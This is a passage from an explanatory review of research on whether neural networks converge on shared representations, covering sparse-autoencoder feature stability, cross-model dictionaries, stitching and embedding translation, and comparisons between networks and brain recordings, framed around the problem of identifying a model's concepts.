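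As You and colleagues required closer agreement on distances, the rise in similarity with model size flattened out for both neighbours and trees. Larger models agree more about which items are related, but there is much less sign that they are converging on the distances between them. The same pattern appeared with a different distance measure and in comparisons between video and text.

### Where the re-analyses conflict

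Gröger and colleagues describe the shared structure as local. Koepke and colleagues call it coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the set. For You and colleagues, the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global.

Koepke and colleagues have the better evidence on the first disagreement. A set of 1,024 items can't show whether two models agree about fine distinctions if few of the items are nearly alike. Adding millions of items makes the test possible, and the agreement between vision and language models mostly disappears.

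The study by You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items, so the objection applies to their trees as well. A spanning tree through 15 million items would still consist largely of links between nearest neighbours. Vision and language models agree on only about one in a thousand of those, so the trees would probably overlap less too. That wouldn't affect their finding about distances, which holds for the relations the networks do share.

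Gröger and colleagues found that corrected CKA grew little, while Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models come close to the CKA ceiling. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a score can be high without rising. The two studies also used different captions, and longer descriptions raised the corrected CKA on the original 1,024 photographs from 0.66 to 0.82.

Differences in how many neighbours the studies counted may explain some of the apparent conflict over whether networks agree more as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend flattens when they count 100 neighbours out of 1,024, or about 10% of the items. Koepke and colleagues found no trend when they counted 10 out of a million. At about 1% of the items, both groups found that agreement clearly rose with ability, at least among the older language models. So agreement improved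 mainly on medium-sized groups of related things.

Together, the experiments support modest convergence between vision and language models. The models share coarse categories and many relations between items, but they don't share a detailed geometry, and nobody has shown that they are approaching one. Models trained on the same kind of data have much more in common. Still, matching a network trained only on text with one trained only on images is an unusually hard test of convergence, and even there the agreement is far above chance.

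### What this means for translating concepts

Huh and colleagues expected that if two representations were aligned, a simple, easily found function would convert one into the other. Coarse agreement would allow part of that conversion. A translator could probably find the region of a network's representation that contains gemstones, because gemstones are near one another in both networks.

The owner of the SmartVault needs to tell a diamond from a convincing fake. Vision and language models agree least on items that are nearly alike, so a translation based on shared categories could distinguish diamonds from lorries but fail to distinguish a diamond from the fake.

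*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from the philosophy of mind, called the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network activates whenever the network receives a picture of a diamond or of a good glass copy. We could say that it represents diamonds and is sometimes mistaken, or that it correctly represents "diamond or glass copy". Scores based on how representations vary together can't settle which description is right, and two networks with the same ambiguity would match perfectly. The paper suggests paying more attention to what a system uses a representation for.

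However, low similarity doesn't rule out a good translation. Suppose two networks each represent four photographs of vehicles as vectors, where the first number depends on the type of vehicle and the second on the direction it faces.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchback facing left | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hatchback facing right | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Van facing left | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
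| Van facing right | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

The nearest neighbour of the hatchback facing left is the van facing left in network A, but the other hatchback in network B. Every other photograph also has a different nearest neighbour in each network, so their mKNN at k = 1 is 0. Yet we can translate A into B exactly by tripling the first number and dividing the second by three.

Now suppose network B loses its second number. The hatchbacks are still each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the vans, so the mKNN is still 0. But no translation from B to A can work, because B now has no information about which way a vehicle faces. The score is the same whether the translation is trivial or impossible. To find out which case applies to real networks, researchers have to look for particular features inside them and try to build the translation.

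## Do networks contain the same features, and can one be translated into another?

A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that represents one recognisable property of the input, such as a curved line or a mention of a nationality. If two networks had the same features, translating between them would only require a list matching each feature in one to its counterpart in the other.

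### Universality in vision networks

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that different networks form analogous features and circuits, even when they learn different tasks. They called this universality. A circuit is a group of features and the connections between them.

Their best example was a family of units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own angle. The researchers could see from the connections how the network builds these units out of simpler line and curve detectors, and when they set the connections by hand to match, the result behaved much like the original. They found curve detectors in three other well-known vision networks. All four networks also had units that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps locate an object's edge against an out-of-focus background. These units are more persuasive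 evidence than the curve detectors, because nobody had thought of such a feature before finding it.

Olah and colleagues described their evidence as anecdotal, and it covered only simple visual features. They also warned against relying on correlation. A fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same photographs, but they are different features. To rule out such confusions, researchers would also have to show that the same connections form.

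In an older experiment, reported in *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained copies of one image classifier from different random starting points and matched up neurons whose responses correlated. Only some neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies. Sometimes a group of neurons in one copy covered the same range of activity as a group in another, even though no individual neurons matched between the two groups.

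### Clocks and pizzas

Tiny networks trained on arithmetic are simple enough for researchers to compare the whole algorithms the networks learn. Researchers often use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2.

Networks that learn this task place the numbers around a circle. With n numbers on the dial, the number a sits at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/n. The whole number f, called the frequency, sets how far around the circle each step goes. Researchers have described two ways to add a and b using the circle.

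The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. With f = 1 on a 12-hour dial, 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°, so their sum is at 240°, which is 8 o'clock. The "pizza" algorithm adds the two positions as vectors:

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

For 3 and 5, the result points halfway between them, towards 4 o'clock. For 2 and 6 it also points towards 4, and for 9 and 11 it points towards 10, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 8 lands on the line between 4 and 10, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 1 and 7 because they are opposite each other and cancel out. Networks can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

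*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) reported that small changes to a network's design determined which algorithm it learned. This looked like a counterexample to universality, since the networks had the same task and data.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a wider class of such tasks in networks of several designs. They described one family of algorithms and features that covered everything the networks learned, but which members a given network used, and the order in which it learned them, were arbitrary.

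Later work has largely removed the counterexample. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from the original study and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' activity lay in a flat disc, the shape that the pizza algorithm produces. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus instead of a disc, so the network's design still had some influence on the shape.

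Clock and pizza networks differ even less at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both narrow down the answer in the same way. Each frequency picks out a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the candidate that the frequencies have in common.

So whether two networks share an algorithm depends partly on how detailed a description we use. The abstract description is enough to understand how a network adds, but anyone who wants to edit a network also needs to know which frequencies that network uses.

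### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In large networks, a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks fit in extra features by spreading each one over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for unpacking them. It is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activity of a larger one. It rewrites each activity vector h as a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

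z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the common TopK type, it keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the encoder (W_enc and b_enc) and the decoder (W_dec and b_dec) so that the rebuilt vector ĥ is as close to h as possible. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the set of features is the SAE's dictionary. A researcher, or more often a language model, reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and describes the feature.

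Researchers usually judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the network's activity that the rebuilt vectors reproduce. A high score means the dictionary is sufficient to describe the activity, but another dictionary could do equally well.

### Same network, same data, different features

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would reveal *the* features of a network, so that someone could list them all and check for signs of danger. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activity from the same network, in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of their adjustable numbers.

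Features have no fixed order in a dictionary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them one to one between dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

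Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses features that another would find.

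The share of features that match falls as the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that two runs of its Gemini SAEs matched on 91.8% of features with a dictionary of 512, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. This suggests that separate runs divide the activity into similar broad parts but subdivide those parts differently. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that broad groups of features may be more consistent than single ones.

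The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it is trained on, and they can keep changing long after it has learned to reconstruct a model's activity well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. After 5 million tokens, an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B could reconstruct activity nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

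### Is the instability in the tool or in the network?

In all these experiments the network stays the same, so it can't be the source of the difference between two runs. The runs may differ because the network has a definite list of features that SAEs are bad at finding, or because it has no such list.

An invented example shows how a network could lack one. Suppose it represents hue as a point on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. One SAE might learn these three directions as its features and describe yellow as red plus green. Another might learn yellow, cyan and magenta, and describe red as yellow plus magenta. Both sets of features span the same plane and describe every hue perfectly. Yet the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's test the SAEs have no features in common.

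Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that something like this happens in practice. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% reappeared at most 5% of the time. Together, though, these unstable features covered much the same space of directions from run to run.

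Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this explanation could work by building artificial data from 100 known features. They gave 80 of them unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises the same way.

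The unstable features also matter less to GPT-2's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction, removing stable ones damaged the predictions far more, even though they removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for how rarely those activate. Unstable features mostly concerned spelling and punctuation, while descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meanings.

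The type of SAE made a large difference, although the network and the layer were the same.

| SAE type | Features active at once | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on feature strength | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

Much of the instability therefore comes from the SAEs, but the stable features depend on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of that network's features could still score well, so a readable description is poor evidence that a network has the concept described.

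This is more encouraging for ontology identification than the 30% figure alone. Two SAEs that learn different individual features may still find the same region of activity containing a concept. But a human concept may be one of many directions in that region, like orange on the colour wheel, and no list of features would include it. Researchers would have to find it another way, such as by using labelled examples.

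### One dictionary for four models

SAEs from different networks are even harder to compare, because their feature directions lie in different spaces and have no angle between them. Researchers can instead run both networks on the same text and check whether two features activate strongly at the same points.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues trained an SAE for each of four language models with about 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They then matched each feature with the most correlated feature in another model's SAE. The median correlation was about 0.44, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds. If that one pair of runs is typical, the choice of seed doesn't fully explain the differences between models.

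It could still be due to the SAEs rather than the models, because separately trained dictionaries may draw different axes on the same space. In *SharedSAE* (2026), Ognev, Vasson and colleagues therefore trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features for all four models together. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so feature number 8,319 is a different direction in each, but it is supposed to mean the same thing. (In an early version it responded to the word "free" in all four.)

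During training, a program cuts the text into pieces that match across all four models' tokens, and each model's encoder computes a strength for every feature. The program scales these strengths so that no model dominates, adds them up across the models, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals for all four. Half the time, it instead chooses the 128 from one random model's strengths alone, so that each model learns to work without the others. Each decoder then learns to rebuild its own model's activity, both from that model's feature strengths and from each of the other models'.

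The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as the four dedicated SAEs. When each model selected its features independently, the median correlation between models was 0.79, about 1.8 times the figure for features matched afterwards. On a typical token, all four models selected the same 59 of their 128 features, compared with about three expected by chance.

### Which tests escape the training objective

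Correlations like these are less impressive than they sound, because training rewards them. It requires the models to select the same features and give them strengths that the other decoders can use. Ognev and colleagues accept that training optimises two of their three criteria for sharing. It doesn't directly reward the third, that a feature should have the same meaning in every model.

In an early version of the experiment, removing the reward for rebuilding one another's activity lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Much of the agreement remained, but the models still chose features jointly, so this test removed only part of the pressure to agree.

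Adding new models is a harder test. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and fitted an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. They repeated this with each of the four models as the added one. On average, the added model kept 97.9% of the explained variance of its own dedicated SAE, and its features correlated with the others' as well as if it had been included from the start. Results were about as good for models that hadn't been used in designing the experiment, including Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, which has a substantially different internal design. Because the dictionary was frozen first, its features can't have been a compromise to fit the added models. Still, an added model's encoder is trained to select the same features as the other encoders, so the test shows only that a simple encoder can read those features from the added model's activity.

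The test of meaning gave a positive but narrower result. A language model wrote descriptions for a sample of 100 features, and an automatic procedure scored how clearly each description picked out the texts on which the feature was active. Only about one in six descriptions worked in at least one model, and those averaged 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across all four models.

Training doesn't require two features to lie at the same angle to each other in every model. For the features that all four models use, these arrangements had a correlation of 0.31 between models, where chance would give about zero. Models can evidently share features without arranging them in the same way. The agreement is real but fairly weak, much like the partial agreement between distances in vision models and in language models.

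The models also use the features differently. Ognev and colleagues changed a feature's strength and measured whether the model's behaviour changed as the feature's description would suggest. Features that were clear in one model were nearly always clear in another, with a correlation of about 0.93, but the correlation for effects on behaviour was only 0.37. Two models may thus both detect that a text mentions a contract but use that information differently.

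Many of the clearest examples of shared features are for single words such as "free" and "United". Ognev and colleagues searched for more abstract features, starting from 13 kinds of concept that earlier interpretability research had reported. Most candidates failed because they responded to a related topic rather than the concept itself. One of the few that passed was a feature for positive evaluation that worked in two languages.

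### Joining two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use what another has computed. Researchers take the lower layers of network A and the upper layers of network B, freeze both, and train a simple layer to connect them. If the combined network does its task nearly as well as B, then A's activity must contain the information B's upper layers need. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) found that image networks trained in quite different ways, with and without labels, could be stitched with little loss of accuracy.

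But stitched networks can work well even if their representations contain different information. Suppose network A sorts fruit by colour and network B sorts it by shape. If every banana in the training set is yellow and every apple is red, the connecting layer can turn "yellow" into "long and curved", and the combined network will name each of these fruits correctly but fail on a green banana.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu stitched together networks that relied on very different cues. They could even stitch clusters of random noise, or networks trained on another task and another kind of data, into networks that recognise handwritten digits or photographs. The connecting layer only has to send each cluster of inputs to a place that B's upper layers associate with the right answer. Good performance after stitching therefore shows that A separates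 the inputs that B needs to separate, but not that it does so for the same reason.

A translator for the SmartVault could go wrong in the same way by connecting the human concept "the diamond is safe" to the AI's concept "the pedestal looks undisturbed".

### Translating without a dictionary

Stitching trains the connecting layer using the right answers. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) describes a stricter test without them. It uses embeddings, the vectors that some language models produce to summarise a whole text. One set came from one model and one collection of texts, and the other came from a second model and a different collection. The researchers had no information about which vectors in the two sets corresponded.

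The translators map vectors through a common space and are trained under a few general constraints. A second network, trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, should be unable to do so. A vector translated there and back should return to where it started. Vectors that were close together before translation should stay close afterwards.

For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the target model's own vectors for the same texts. In some cases, each translation could be matched to the right text out of more than 8,000. This is like aligning two unlabelled maps of a country by the positions of its towns, which works only if the towns form a distinctive pattern that is nearly the same on both maps. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models share structure.

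It applies to whole-text summaries from models trained for similar purposes, though. Even if we know that two models place a legal contract in corresponding spots, we don't know which features of the contract put it there.

### An adapter for each model

Building a separate translator for every pair of models would soon become unmanageable, since 20 models make 190 pairs. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), Kim, Mun and Han instead connect each model to one common space through two simple adapters, one into the space and one out of it. They trained the space on four language models, froze it, and then added a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only that model's adapters.

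When one model's vector for a piece of text was compared in the common space with 3,600 vectors from another model, the nearest one came from the same text more than 99% of the time. But identifying a text takes much less information than preserving everything the model computed about it. OLMo passed this test easily even though its adapters lost about a quarter of the variation in its activity.

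Kim and colleagues then trained one SAE on the common space, without labels showing which model each vector came from. To see whether a feature means the same thing in two models, they listed the texts that activate it most strongly in each and measured the overlap, which is the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Over 590 candidate features, the median overlap was 0.57. If the two lists are equally long, that means about 73% of the texts on one are also on the other. For the top tenth of features, the overlap was 0.78 or more. The examples they print, such as a feature for nationalities, come from this top tenth.

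Kim and colleagues also fed one model's translated activity into another model's upper layers. The combined model predicted the same next token as the receiving model alone 72–88% of the time, while the two original models agreed only 59–67% of the time. This test avoids the main problem with stitching, because nobody had trained the adapters to produce the right predictions. But it is easier in another way, because they replaced only the activity at the last token and kept the receiving model's own record of the earlier text.

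The receiving model also kept its own tendencies. When Qwen's upper layers used Llama's activity to complete a sentence about which AI the model was, they produced "I am Qwen."

These results apply to models chosen for compatibility. Before building the common space, Kim and colleagues tested nine candidates by fitting a linear map between each one and a Llama model. With these maps, they could find the matching text among 4,096 about 99% of the time for four candidates, but less than 5% of the time for the other five, which included models from the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They left those five out, so the median overlap of 0.57 doesn't cover them.

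The linear map may have failed on the five models because of quirks such as the scale of their activity, or because it was fitted at an unsuitable layer, so we can't conclude that they have alien concepts. The four models in *SharedSAE* include a smaller Gemma whose activity differs enormously in scale from the others', and it joined the shared dictionary once the training allowed for that difference. Still, a ready-made translation method failed on more than half of the candidates, even though all were language models trained by roughly similar methods.

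### Shared concepts or a fitted mapping

A successful translation is weak evidence that two networks share concepts if it would also have succeeded had their concepts differed. The more help a method gets in matching the networks, the more likely this is.

| Test | What the mapping learns from | Could it succeed with different concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on a task | The right answers | Yes, even with clusters of noise |
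| Adapters to a common space | The same texts in every model | In part, since texts can match although some of their content is lost |
| Shared dictionary, original models | The same texts, with rewards for agreeing | In part, since the features are chosen to suit all the models |
| Shared dictionary, models added later | The same texts and a fixed list of features | Less easily, since the list was made without them |
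| Translation of unpaired embeddings | Two unmatched sets of vectors | Hardly, since only the shared pattern can guide it |

By this standard, the unpaired translations and the frozen dictionary are good evidence that language models share many features. The unpaired translations depend on structure that the translator had to find, and the frozen dictionary extends to models that weren't used to build it. Stitching trained on a task shows only that a mapping can be fitted. The universal adapter is stronger evidence than stitching but weaker than the other two. Its mapping is fitted to matched texts, but the translated activity then works in ways it wasn't trained to.

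These tests all measure agreement on ordinary text, and none includes a search for inputs on which two matched features activate differently. The mappings also only link one network's features to another's, so a person who wants to use them still has to work out what the features in at least one network represent. Descriptions of what features represent are the weakest part of the evidence.

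## Do networks share concepts with people?

A translation between two networks helps a person only if one of the networks has concepts that the person shares. Huh and colleagues expect networks to have such concepts. They argue that brains and networks must both efficiently extract the structure behind images, sounds and text. Evolution also honed human vision on tasks that engineers now give to networks, such as detecting and classifying objects. A LessWrong literature review, *do deep neural networks have brain like representations*, connects the question to safety, because a match with brains could affect how hard ontology identification is. The review does not reach strong conclusions.

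Most of the evidence comes from brain recordings. One method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, each a millimetre or two across. Other studies instead use people's judgments of which things seem alike.

### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

In the first method, people look at pictures or read sentences in a scanner, and a network processes the same material. A regression then learns to predict each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, choose the weights W that minimise

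‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

X is the network's activity, with one row per picture, and Y is the brain's. λ sets a penalty on large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise. Researchers then predict the brain's responses to pictures that weren't used to fit the regression. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the recordings. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models and found that 22 used this method.

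The second method is representational similarity analysis. It works as it does for two networks, but the brain's responses replace those of one network.

Regression and similarity comparison can disagree completely about whether a network matches a brain region. Suppose a network represents four balls by two numbers, one for colour (0 for red, 10 for blue) and one for size (0 for small, 1 for large), and a brain region responds only to size. Regression gives colour no weight and predicts the region's responses perfectly. But the network places balls of the same colour closest together, while the region responds identically to balls of the same size, and the rank correlation between their pairwise similarities is zero.

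So a good regression score shows that information the brain uses is present in the network and easy to read out, but not that the network organises its representations around that information. Similarity analysis comes closer to testing the organisation, but its results can be misleading if the pictures are poorly chosen. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* demonstrates that two systems can get a high similarity score even though they classify objects in qualitatively different ways. For example, if every aeroplane in a set of photographs is in front of a blue sky, a system that sorts by background will look much like one that recognises aeroplanes.

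Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that neither method measures what individual neurons respond to. A match therefore doesn't show that the brain and the network divide the world in the same way.

### How noise limits a score

A voxel responds a little differently each time a person sees the same picture. If its responses to two showings correlate at ρ, even a perfect model of the underlying response can't be expected to correlate with a single recording at more than √ρ. If ρ is 0.25, the limit is 0.5, and a network that scored 0.3 on this voxel would have reached 60% of that limit.

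Researchers often divide the raw correlation by such a limit, called the noise ceiling. The survey *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023) describes a widely used metric, Brain Score, that works this way. The correction matters because raw scores are usually low, which may reflect poor recordings rather than real differences.

It doesn't protect against the opposite mistake. Recordings also contain reliable signals that have little to do with concepts, such as slow drifts during a scan, and a network can score well by predicting them.

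### The part that networks share

If networks share concepts with each other but not with people, the dimensions they have in common should be absent from human brains. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) tested this on more than 200,000 dimensions from vision networks. The dimensions were principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activity varies, ordered from most variation to least.

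They gave each dimension two scores. For universality, they predicted the dimension from the activity of each of the other networks in a set and took the median correlation. For brain similarity, they predicted it from the fMRI recordings of eight people who all saw the same 872 photographs, and took the average. Studies usually predict brain activity from the network instead, but predicting the network from the brain picks out which parts of the network are also in the brain.

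| What differs between the networks | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation of the two scores | After allowing for a component's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Design | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random starting point, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions were found in only one network and had no counterpart in the brain. A small number were both widely shared among networks and strongly brain-like. Very few were brain-like without being shared, which is relevant to CCN's *Community Event* (2025), a conference debate about whether features that networks don't share are necessarily unlike the brain's.

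The last column matters because shared dimensions tend to have large variation. Allowing for this weakens the relationship considerably but doesn't remove it. The untrained networks have the highest correlation, but their shared dimensions were much less brain-like than those of trained networks. The untrained networks' shared dimensions captured things like broad gradients of light, whereas those in a late layer of trained networks grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food.

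Chen and Bonner then kept only a network's five or ten most universal dimensions. Its similarity to the brain hardly fell, and for trained networks it rose slightly. Hosseini and colleagues also found in 2024 that the structure networks share fits human visual cortex better than the structure they don't share. Mahner, Roth and colleagues cite this work in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*.

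The LessWrong post *universal dimensions of visual representation* calls the study some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The study is good evidence against today's vision networks converging on something alien. But if five dimensions are enough to produce the usual similarity score, that score mostly reflects very broad distinctions. It can't show whether a network and a person distinguish a diamond from a glass copy in the same way.

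Chen and Bonner also warn that universality depends on which networks are compared. If researchers trained twenty networks to count red pixels, the count would be a universal dimension with no counterpart in the brain.

### Size, training and type of picture

Earlier comparisons mostly used networks that differed in several ways at once. Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels, and changed one factor at a time. They used fMRI to locate brain activity and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, to time it.

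Training raised the average correlation across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09. The best voxel reached 0.45, and the average is low partly because it includes voxels far outside the visual system. The order of processing also matched, with a correlation of 0.96. The model's early layers best predicted the brain's earliest responses, and its late layers best predicted the latest ones.

Model size had a smaller effect. The average match rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, so a fiftyfold increase in size improved the match by about 11%. The improvement was consistent across the four sizes tested.

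To test the third factor, the type of image, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one model on 10 million images each. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope pictures of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the copy trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best in nearly every region.

The model came to resemble early visual areas quickly, but needed far more data to resemble the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. The regions it matched later tended to be those that expand more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88).

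These experiments are better evidence about causes than a survey of existing networks would be. They support the prediction that models match people more closely as they improve, at least within one family of vision models and up to the sizes tested. They don't show that this trend will continue in systems that see better than people do.

### Language models and the memory of the scanner

The best-known result on language comes from a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models with three sets of recordings of human brain activity. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, matched the recordings best, and in one set it explained all the variation that wasn't due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the recordings better. Even untrained models did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that their design is inherently brain-like.

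Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found a serious flaw in earlier studies, which had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. The regression could therefore be trained on one sentence in a passage and tested on the next. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading.

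To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no language. It recorded only which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were. On the main fMRI dataset, it predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did, and it accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. On a second fMRI dataset, recorded while people listened to stories, its score was more than 100 times GPT-2 XL's.

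Feghhi and colleagues then kept whole passages together, so the regression was tested on passages not used to fit it. GPT-2 XL now explained only 3–4% of the variation in the main dataset, before correcting for noise, and did no better than chance on the stories. Sentence length and position accounted for almost everything the untrained model could predict. For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added features step by step.

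| Features | Share of GPT-2 XL's success explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position of the sentence | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus which sense of the word applies | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus the structure of the sentence | 89.9% | 97.8% |

In a third dataset, recorded with electrodes on the brain's surface, the position of a word in its sentence accounted for 82% of the trained model's success. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2025) extended the criticism to more models and methods. *Open reviews* (2025) discusses that paper and explains that the same problem affects almost any data recorded over time.

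This is a strong case against the claim that brains and language models process sentences in the same way, but a weaker one against the claim that they share concepts. Fixed word vectors place "dog" near "cat" and far from "invoice", and adding them roughly doubled the explained share in the first experiment. So part of what GPT-2 XL and the brain share seems to be word meanings, which are closer to an ontology than sentence processing is.

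Other results suggest that some of the match between language models and brain activity remains after controls. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match survives when researchers compress the models' activity into fewer dimensions, and that it appears only for models trained on human language. Sentence length alone wouldn't produce that pattern. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites an experiment by Tuckute and colleagues, who used text generated with a language model to raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. That result is harder to attribute to scanner drift, although the effect could still come from something simple, such as how unexpected the words are.

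### Do better language models match the brain better?

Several studies report that networks share concepts with people. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) used similarity analysis to compare 23 models with fMRI recordings, and found that the match rose with model size, the amount of training data and performance on standard tests. One study in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues found that each doubling of model size improved predictions of brain activity by about the same amount.

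Larger models usually have longer vectors, though, and this helps a regression even if the model has learned nothing. An untrained network turns each sentence into thousands of numbers, and some combination of them will probably correlate with the sentence's length or position. A longer vector gives the regression more numbers to combine, so it is likely to fit better.

Lin and colleagues controlled for this in a study included in López-Cardona and colleagues' review. They compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same design and width, and counted only the gain from training. The advantage of large models shrank and in some cases reversed. Another study in the review found that models trained on 100 million words, about as much language as a child might encounter, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions.

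López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the match tends to grow with scale and performance, though neither fully explains it. That conclusion seems a little too strong, since many of the studies showing growth lack Lin and colleagues' control. Language models may gain most of their resemblance to the brain early and then improve in ways the recordings can't detect.

Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, found a similar problem with recordings of six people watching 180 minutes of a television comedy. They compared the viewers' fMRI activity with the activity of vision and language models given the same video or its captions, and scored the match by shared nearest neighbours. For a baseline, they shifted the brain and model recordings relative to each other in time. This removes the match in content but keeps the smoothness of each recording, whereas the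 shuffling in null calibration would destroy both. The actual match was well above the baseline. But within each family of models, the baseline rose with model size almost exactly as the raw score did, so the larger models scored higher because their activity was smoother, not because they agreed more with the brain about content.

### Models trained on brain waves

Waehner and colleagues focused mainly on networks trained on brain activity itself. Their 14 models, from five families, learned from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. The researchers measured each model's ability by how well its activity predicted standard properties of the recording, such as the strength of different brain rhythms.

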